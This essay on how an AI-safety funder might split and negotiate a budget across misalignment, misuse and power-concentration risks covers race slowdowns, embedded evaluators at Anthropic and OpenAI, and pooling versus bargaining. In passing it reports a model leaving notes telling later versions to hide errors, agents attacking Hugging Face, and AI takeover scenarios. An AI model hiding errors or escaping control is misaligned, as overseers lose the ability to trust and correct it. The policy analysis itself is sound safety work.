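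Two projects may not be a compromise between one and several, because the teams care about racing and checks on power, and these don't necessarily change smoothly with the number of projects. A funder can test whether a middle option is a compromise by asking each team to compare it with the rival team's plan as well as its own.

### Slowing the race to build AGI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that alignment research makes misuse easier, but they think many social measures avoid this tradeoff. They call a measure a "uniform improvement" if it reduces the risk of either an AI takeover or catastrophic misuse without increasing the other. Their main example is anything that weakens the race between companies or states to build AGI, because developers in a hurry neglect precautions of every kind. Other possibilities are compulsory risk assessments by outsiders with extensive access, clear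 liability for harm, checks on who a company's customers are, and compulsory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

People disagree about how well each of these measures would work, but someone who expects liability law to greatly reduce misuse has no clear reason to think it would make a takeover more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this a substantive but not conclusive reason to give such measures more weight than narrow technical work. They add that nobody can predict whether companies or governments will build AGI. Early rules may also rest on too little evidence and backfire, while rules made later may not come in time to address the danger.

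A slower race benefits the misalignment bucket by allowing more time to test and fix systems. The size of the benefit depends on the kind of takeover expected. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that once someone has released a hostile system powerful enough to overcome humanity, laws and institutions can do little about it. If people instead hand over control gradually because each company or country fears falling behind, reducing competition addresses the cause directly.

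The misuse bucket gains time for regulators to adapt and for companies to improve their safeguards. Social measures may be worth more to this bucket than to the misalignment bucket, because misuse depends on who has access to AI, what they want and who is watching them.

The case for a uniform improvement is weaker for the power concentration bucket. It should not make a seizure of power more likely, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count seizures as misuse, but power can also concentrate without one. An agreement among the leading companies on a common pace protects their lead if it also binds newcomers. If it binds only the leaders, smaller rivals can catch up, which would reduce the concentration of power but might increase the risk of misalignment, since the rivals could be less careful.

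The most likely objection from everyone is that no company will slow down unless the others do. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

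Anthropic had been speeding up before Amodei's call. In an 11-week investigation, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the year since October 2025 came before the call, so the figure doesn't show whether the call had any effect. But Anthropic had not stopped training, since The Indian Express lists an unreleased model whose training ended in September or October.

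A slowdown is harder to design if METR is right about what caused the speedup. METR attributed most of it to AI's own help with research, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs might therefore leave much of the speedup in place. A slowdown would probably also require companies to let outsiders inspect how they use AI internally.

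### Limits on the leading project

Forethought suggests ways to keep an AI project's lead from becoming so large that nobody could resist the project. Outsiders could oversee how the project trains and uses its AI. The law could require it to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rival developers the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

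Of these rules, selling weights would best address power concentration because it caps the project's lead, but it would increase the risk of misuse because every buyer is another target for thieves. It would also keep rivals within reach of the leader, which might increase the risk of misalignment by encouraging racing. Cheap access through the project's own service is a better compromise, because the project could still refuse criminals and withdraw a faulty model, while outsiders would get most of the benefit. As with the safeguards for a merged project, a strong enough leader could ignore any of these rules.

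Whether a bucket should accept a compromise can depend on the default, which is what happens if the buckets don't agree. The illustrative buckets scored Forethought's limited central project at 8, 3 and −2, and all three preferred it to a lottery over a merger bill. But if the buckets are deciding how to spend their $90 million, power concentration can get −1 by refusing, so it should reject the project.

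A package of projects could bring it back. If the funder put slightly more than $15 million into whistleblower protection and the rest into advocacy for the limited project, the package would score just above −1 under power concentration, about 6.7 under misalignment and about 2.5 under misuse. The last two scores are well above those buckets' defaults of 1. A funder can therefore look for a compromise among combinations of projects, even when every project on its own fails with one bucket.

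Forethought also recommends work that would be useful whether there is one AI project or several, such as research that makes strong information security cheaper. Better security reduces the risk of misuse by making model weights harder to steal, and the risk of misalignment by protecting the lead that would let a careful developer slow down. It also reduces the risk of power concentration by weakening one argument for merging projects, because several companies could then afford to protect themselves. The main objection is that companies often improve security by telling fewer people what they are doing.

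### Openness without published weights

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025), who runs the AI Futures Project, guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects the developers of AGI to keep it secret for longer because they fear rivals, public anger and government interference. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and if the system were aligned, that group could use it to take over.

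Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He now favours a middle position. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people in charge of them. Scientists would study the newest models and the company's safety case. The weights would stay guarded, out of terrorists' reach. To get there, he wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, and companies to commit to several practices once their models pass agreed benchmark scores:

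- publishing the best scores of their internal models
- giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company
- publishing a safety case, keeping it up to date and letting employees criticise it in public without prior approval

This would help the misalignment bucket by putting many more people to work on finding faults, with Kokotajlo estimating 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower. It suits the bucket's concerns well because a small team under pressure has an incentive to believe that its own system is fine.

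For people worried about misuse, this compromise keeps the weights guarded but adds many new users. If one researcher in a thousand were dishonest or careless with a password, about ten of 10,000 accounts would be a risk. Monitoring would catch some of them. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks people exaggerate this harm, since the best-informed foreign governments will already know most of it. That argument is stronger for governments than for small criminal groups, which have no spies inside AI companies.

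Publicity helps address the power concentration bucket's concern by making it harder for a small group to seize control unnoticed. But Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions. A commenter on his post argues that whoever chooses a superintelligent system's goals holds the power, and that this will be the developers unless they tell the President, who could then take control. If the developers try to consult the public instead, the commenter sees no reliable way to combine so many people's preferences.

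Even with this objection, the plan is better than secrecy for this bucket, though perhaps not by much. Kokotajlo is less sure of the list of commitments than of the reasons for openness.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for an outside organisation, with much of the access employees have. They come closest to the joint inspection in the illustrative example. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why misalignment calls for them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then a misaligned model might already have been in use inside the company, where it could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and rules, which can't be assessed by testing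 the model alone. The attack on Hugging Face arose at an earlier stage of development than such tests would have covered.

Training can also produce warning signs that outsiders never see. OpenAI has disclosed that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

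In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same for his company. Both companies had begun to act on the promise by late November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that its first phase involved four organisations.

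| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access, needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six staff for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Two planned assessments |
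| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous. METR's staff have company computers, offices and about as much access as Anthropic's risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic's other evaluators had much less access at that stage.

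OpenAI's evaluators, from Apollo Research, work under tighter limits. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is embarrassing. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what those employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential to the arrangement.

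Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

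Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the scheme falls short of the promise but is glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible partners. That seems fair for the misalignment bucket, because six people with four months and access to unreleased models can learn far more than outsiders who test a finished product.

Misuse and power concentration get less coverage. In the table, only SecureBio's task is devoted to misuse, and it has the weakest terms. None of the tasks is about power concentration. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, but a model secretly loyal to a company's leaders would be doing what some of its developers intended. Because METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, it can't check whether a powerful customer is using the models to spy on opponents.

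The real schemes therefore resemble a narrower version of joint inspection. If the illustrative misalignment, misuse and power concentration buckets scored them at 6, 2 and 0, all three would still prefer funding them to the default. But the power concentration bucket would have good reason to ask for a wider scope before agreeing.

### What evaluators can publish

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says they came out of an earlier project, not the embedded scheme. But they are the best available evidence of what outsiders can achieve with this kind of access.

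METR's evaluators publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider probably could not have reached that conclusion from published information alone.

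Readers could not check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

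The buckets disagree again about the redactions. People focused on misalignment have reason to accept McCandlish's argument, because publishing a recipe for faster progress would intensify the race. People focused on power concentration want the public to be able to check what companies do, and accepting the argument also protects Anthropic's lead. METR's approach partly satisfies both sides by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on trust. The buckets could also agree that a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, should see the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

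### Who designs and runs a compromise

The companies currently choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Money can also compromise evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI. Mowshowitz takes this as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but he thinks its task looks much like contract work.

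A philanthropic funder could pay evaluators instead of the companies doing so. It would then have some influence over the scope of the evaluations, and could make its funding conditional on evaluators looking for secret loyalties. The companies would still control what evaluators can access. OpenAI connected its scheme to the voluntary White House Accord, and neither a grant nor a voluntary accord can force a company to show an inspector something it wants to hide. A court might be able to force disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, alleging 80 incidents of lost control.

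If a government agency could enter every AI company, read its secrets and stop its training runs, whoever controlled the agency would have extraordinary power over the industry. Kokotajlo expects a President who is in on a secret AGI project to treat a whistleblower as a traitor, and inspectors who answered only to that President would make the problem worse. An evaluator that can only publish its findings is much less dangerous but easier to ignore.

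Private inspection can become concentrated too. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy or a serious error at one small nonprofit could affect two of the leading developers. Using several evaluators with different funders would reduce this risk, but it would also give more people access to dangerous systems, which is a drawback for the misuse bucket.

Within a single funder, the team that drafts the compromise has an advantage, because the default is so bad that the others will accept almost anything. In the illustrative example, the misalignment team could write an inspection plan that scored 8 for itself, 1.5 for the misuse team and −0.5 for the power concentration team. All three would do better than under the default, but the misalignment team would gain 7 points and the others only half a point each. The funder could instead let each team appoint one inspector and write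 one question that the inspectors must answer. The power concentration team would probably ask who can give the company's most capable model secret instructions, and would want the answer published.

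## Bargaining or a single pooled estimate

The $90 million in the illustrative example belongs to one organisation, but letting each bucket team appoint its own inspector treats the teams as parties with separate interests. If the teams disagree about facts, such as how likely an AI takeover or a coup is, the funder could combine their probabilities into one estimate and fund whatever does best on that estimate. The teams would then have no reason to bargain.

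### Expected choiceworthiness

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) describes a doctor, Susan, whose patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition but kills a patient with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost completely cures both. Susan should choose the third. She can work this out by weighting each outcome by its probability, without imagining a negotiation between the two conditions.

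MacAskill and Ord think moral uncertainty should work the same way. In another version, Susan can give a drug to Anne, a human, or to Charlotte, a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or for as much as a person's. The table shows the total welfare that matters on each view.

| Choice | Chimpanzee counts for nothing | Chimpanzee counts fully | Average |
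|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

This method is called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it. Susan multiplies each view's score by her credence in that view, adds the results, and takes the option with the highest total. As the example shows, pooling can favour a compromise too. MacAskill and Ord defend the method only for views whose scores share a common scale, because the average is undefined without one.

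A cruder rule is to follow whichever view has the most credence, but the result depends on how the views are divided. Suppose the illustrative funder has credences of 50 per cent in misalignment, 30 in misuse and 20 in power concentration, so misalignment gets everything. If the funder split misalignment into sudden takeovers and gradual losses of control, with 25 per cent each, misuse would get everything, although the funder's beliefs hadn't changed. Averaging avoids this problem, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash formula with credences as exponents does too. The unweighted Nash formula still has the problem, because it counts a bucket's gain twice when the bucket is split into two identical halves.

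### Pooling the illustrative budget

When joint inspection scores 5 with every bucket, pooling and bargaining both put the whole budget into it. Suppose instead that AI companies admit inspectors but hide most of what matters, so that inspection scores only 1.5 with each bucket. The averages below assume equal credences and that a point is worth the same in every column.

| Project | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Average |
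|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | 1 | 10 | −5 | 2 |
| Joint inspection | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Single supervised project | 10 | 2 | −8 | 1.33 |
| Whistleblower protection | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Wide release of models | −8 | −9 | 10 | −2.33 |

Pooling puts all $90 million into access limits, which gives the power concentration bucket a score of −5. That bucket would score −1 without an agreement, so it would reject this result in a voluntary bargain. The Nash formula would put about 83 per cent of the money into inspection, 10 per cent into access limits and 7 per cent into the merger campaign, giving the buckets scores of about 2.1, 2.4 and 0.1.

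That deal averages about 1.5, so by the pooled measure bargaining gives up almost a quarter of the value. Even the best deal that leaves no bucket below its default averages only 1.7. If the scores are comparable, this is a serious loss. The average already includes the harm to the power concentration bucket, and the funder would be giving that bucket a veto over a policy that does more good overall. With credences of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, pooling would mean spending everything on the merger campaign, which has a score of −8 in the power concentration bucket.

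But pooling requires judging how much a point in one column is worth in another, and the result is very sensitive to that judgement. The next table keeps the credences equal and changes only the value of a power concentration point relative to the other buckets' points.

| Relative value of a power concentration point | Pooled choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Single supervised project |
| 0.33 to 1.22 | Access limits |
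| 1.22 to 2.83 | Whistleblower protection |
| Above 2.83 | Wide release of models |

The Nash deal is the same in every row. Pooling therefore also rewards a kind of exaggeration that has no effect on the Nash deal. If the power concentration team inflated all its scores by a quarter, a funder that pooled the scores without correcting them would move the entire budget to whistleblower protection.

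### Factual and moral disagreements

Whether the funder can justify a common scale depends on what the buckets disagree about. Most of their disputes over particular projects are at least partly factual.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an AI system to seize power? | Factual | Incidents and tests of new models |
| Would a Western merger make China speed up? | Factual | China's response to earlier US policies |
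| Do chatbots help people make biological weapons? | Factual | Controlled trials |
| Does AI help attackers more than defenders? | Factual | Records of flaws found, fixed and exploited |
| Is lasting tyranny nearly as bad as extinction? | Mostly moral | Argument and reflection |
| May a funder raise one group's risk to lower everyone's? | Moral | Argument and reflection |

Pooling is clearly better than bargaining for the factual questions. Suppose the three teams put the chance of an AI takeover at 30, 10 and 5 per cent. Their average, weighted by credences of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, is 19 per cent. The funder might do better to weight each team by its knowledge of the question, though people who most fear a takeover are more likely to join a misalignment team. Comparing the teams' evidence might show which of them was wrong, but a wager between them would not.

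Moral disagreements are harder to average because the answer can depend on the choice of unit, as it did in the comparison between hens and people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the merger campaign would lower the probability of an AI takeover by half a percentage point and raise the probability of a coup by the same amount. The funder thinks a coup is equally likely to be half as bad as a takeover or twice as bad. If the funder fixes the badness of a takeover at 1, a coup averages 1.25, and the funder should oppose the merger. If it fixes the badness of a coup at 1, a takeover averages 1.25, and it should support the merger.

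Buckets can hide the difference between predictions and value judgements. A credence in "misalignment deserves the most money", for example, combines the two. A funder would learn more by asking each team separately how likely each catastrophe is, how much each project would change that likelihood, and how bad each catastrophe would be.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) compares an AI that seizes power with a human who uses AI to do so. He leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad. He argues mainly on factual grounds, although whether a coup would be worse than an AI takeover looks like a purely moral question.

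Davidson argues that evolution often favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, while developers reward AI models for being kind and honest and can watch them much more closely. But he expects internet text to run out, and future models may learn mostly from automatically scored tasks, such as programming. Those tasks reward getting things done, whether or not the model is kind. An AI with the resulting drives might waste large parts of the future, though he would still expect it to create a good deal of value.

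A human or AI that seized power would be atypical, because most people and perhaps most AI systems would not do so. A takeover by an AI would suggest that its developers had failed to align it. Davidson replies that they might have failed to make it accept human control but still given it fairly good values. A human who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might be sadistic or vengeful. But someone who already ruled the world amid great abundance would have less to gain from mistreating people. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make without following an AI's advice.

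In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter recalls that several people had already considered the question and thought the opposite, that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation. Events since Davidson wrote have also weakened his premise that current models are nicer than people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol's notes telling later versions to hide errors, fit his warning about future training better than his optimism about existing models.

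A funder can pool this kind of disagreement without the problem of units, because it can judge every outcome by one set of values. Suppose it scores a future under a kind ruler at 60, one under an AI that wastes most of its opportunities at 5, and one under a cruel human at −20. A takeover by an AI with a 30 per cent chance of being kind, and otherwise wasteful, would have an expected score of 21.5. A takeover by a human with an even chance of being kind or cruel would score 20. Raising the human's chance of being kind to 60 per cent would increase the human's score to 28 and reverse the ranking.

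Some moral disagreement would remain. Davidson judges AI systems by human moral standards, which he describes as liberal and Western. He mentions only briefly that some people may not care about human extinction in itself. Someone who thinks a future without humans is worthless would reject the score of 60 for a kind AI that replaced us, whatever the evidence about training showed.

### Can the funder build a common scale?

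Supporters of bargaining say that some moral theories have no common scale. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast a theory that recognises only permitted and forbidden acts with one that recognises only better and worse outcomes. It is hard to see how many points on the second theory would equal one forbidden act on the first, but a bargain between them does not require such an exchange rate.

One response is that many theories do share a scale that is independent of all of them. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, attributes this view to MacAskill, Ord and Krister Bykvist, and grants it for the sake of argument. Another response is to construct a scale from the scores. For example, the illustrative funder could divide each bucket's scores by the gap between its best and worst projects. The gaps are 18, 19 and 18 points, so dividing by them barely changes the comparison,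 and access limits still rank first.

Baker objects that this kind of adjustment makes the rule insensitive to the stakes. Suppose one team thinks AI will cause only minor accidents and another thinks it could kill everyone. If the funder rescales both sets of scores to the same range, the minor accidents count for as much as extinction. That would be a poor way to combine factual beliefs, which already share a unit, lives lost or futures spoiled. It is more defensible for moral views that have no such unit.

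### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

A view's influence on a pooled estimate depends on its stakes as well as its credence. In Baker's example, someone can lie to avoid a slightly awkward moment. A Kantian theory scores telling the truth at 10 and lying at −100, while utilitarianism scores them at 1 and 2. With one-third credence in the Kantian theory and two-thirds in utilitarianism, telling the truth averages 4 and lying averages −32. Telling the truth has the higher average whenever credence in the Kantian theory is above 1 in 111.

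This becomes troubling when the stakes are astronomical. In an example of fanaticism from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them because about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. Suppose the illustrative example had a fourth view with 1 per cent credence, and the other three had 33 per cent each. A new project scores 1,000 on the fourth view and −5 on each of the others. Its credence-weighted average is about 5, so under pooling all $90 million would go to a project that is harmful according to views with 99 per cent of the credence.

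Under Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace, the fourth view would have $900,000 to spend or trade with. Raising its score from 1,000 to a million would not give it more money. But bargaining isn't completely immune to fanaticism if the default is bad enough.

Defenders of expected choiceworthiness reply that fanaticism is a general problem in decision theory, so whatever solves it for ordinary risks will probably solve it for moral ones. Baker doubts this. One proposed solution is to cap how much can be at stake, but a morally uncertain person will have some credence in theories that reject any cap. Under total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less sure that fanaticism is a mistake. They cite an argument that any rule avoiding it must be absurdly timid, forbidding even a tiny drop in the chance of success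 in exchange for an arbitrarily larger prize.

Fanaticism is not a strong reason for the three AI risk teams to bargain with one another, since each priority has at least 20 per cent credence in every version of the example. Fanaticism matters more if one team's scores depend on a theory about trillions of future people, in which case the funder should check whether that team would still lead without the theory.

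### Views that may be right

Pooling can also allocate no money to a credible view. Kaczmarek and colleagues return to Jane's choice between deworming and soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in a theory that says a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming, and 40 per cent in one that says the reverse. If the theories share a scale, spending everything on deworming scores 340, a 60–40 split scores 308, and spending everything on soup kitchens scores 260. Pooling therefore gives soup kitchens nothing, although Jane thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they are the better cause.

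Kaczmarek and colleagues think moral uncertainty calls for a good compromise between theories more than a good gamble on them. This is most persuasive when a view expresses a basic value, and much less so when it is a factual prediction. If the misuse team simply overestimates what chatbots can teach a terrorist, giving it a third of the budget doesn't respect any basic value. A pooled estimate can also spread money widely when returns diminish.

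The two methods are mathematically close. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash formula with credences as exponents is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the buckets' gains over the default. A logarithm rises as much when a gain grows from 1 to 2 as when it grows from 4 to 8, so an extra point counts most for the bucket that has gained least. The formula therefore favours even gains, while simple averaging depends only on the total.

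Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) compare bargaining with a form of expected choiceworthiness that builds its scale from the theories' own scores. They find that both have many of the advantages people hoped for from a moral parliament, and they leave open which is better. The illustrative funder's choice between access limits and weak inspection depends mostly on whether it trusts its exchange rate between the buckets' scores.

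### What fixed buckets waste

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, gives a reason against fixed buckets that does not depend on comparing values between them. If each cause gets the same budget every year, the funder will reject good grants in one cause while accepting weak ones in another, and the pattern may reverse the next year. The funder's choices then imply inconsistent values for the two causes.

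Both causes could gain if each lent money to the other in its own weaker year, as in Lloyd's example of a loan, but fixed annual budgets prevent this. Sempere accepts that letting the buckets trade could solve the problem, but he regards this as a hack because the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things such as negotiating skill and stubbornness. He suspects a funder would often do better to work out how much it values progress in each area and then equalise the value of the last dollar across areas and years.

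Sempere's example is a strong case against rigid budgets but a weaker one against bargaining. His preferred remedy requires the common scale that buckets were meant to avoid, and he concedes that estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He recommends investing in better ones, which he thinks would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million. That seems reasonable for a funder with billions, even one that keeps its buckets, since better estimates would also help the teams find trades.

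### One funder or several

Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan did not settle how far to treat worldviews as agents. But a single funder can stop treating them as agents whenever pooling works better. It can require its teams to share their evidence, and it can overrule a team that loses from the pooled choice.

If three separate foundations each had $30 million, nobody could make the power concentration foundation pay for access limits just because they had the highest average score. That foundation would compare the result with what it could achieve alone, and refuse. The default would also depend on what the other foundations were going to fund, so no philosopher or programme officer could choose it for convenience.

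These foundations would still benefit from comparing evidence, since agreeing on the facts might remove some of the conflict. But a foundation that admitted doubts about wide release could weaken its bargaining position, because it would have less to offer in return for concessions. A team inside one organisation has less reason to hide its doubts if the funder pools the budget and rewards accurate estimates.

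A funder may need to pool its teams' beliefs and then bargain with outsiders. Suppose the illustrative funder's pooled estimate favours access limits, but another foundation with the power concentration bucket's values plans to spend $90 million of its own on wide release. If both go ahead, the combined scores are −7 for misalignment, 1 for misuse and 5 for power concentration, which the funder averages to −0.33. If both fund whistleblower protection instead, and returns stay linear, the funder's average rises to 2.67 and the other foundation's score rises from 5 to 8.
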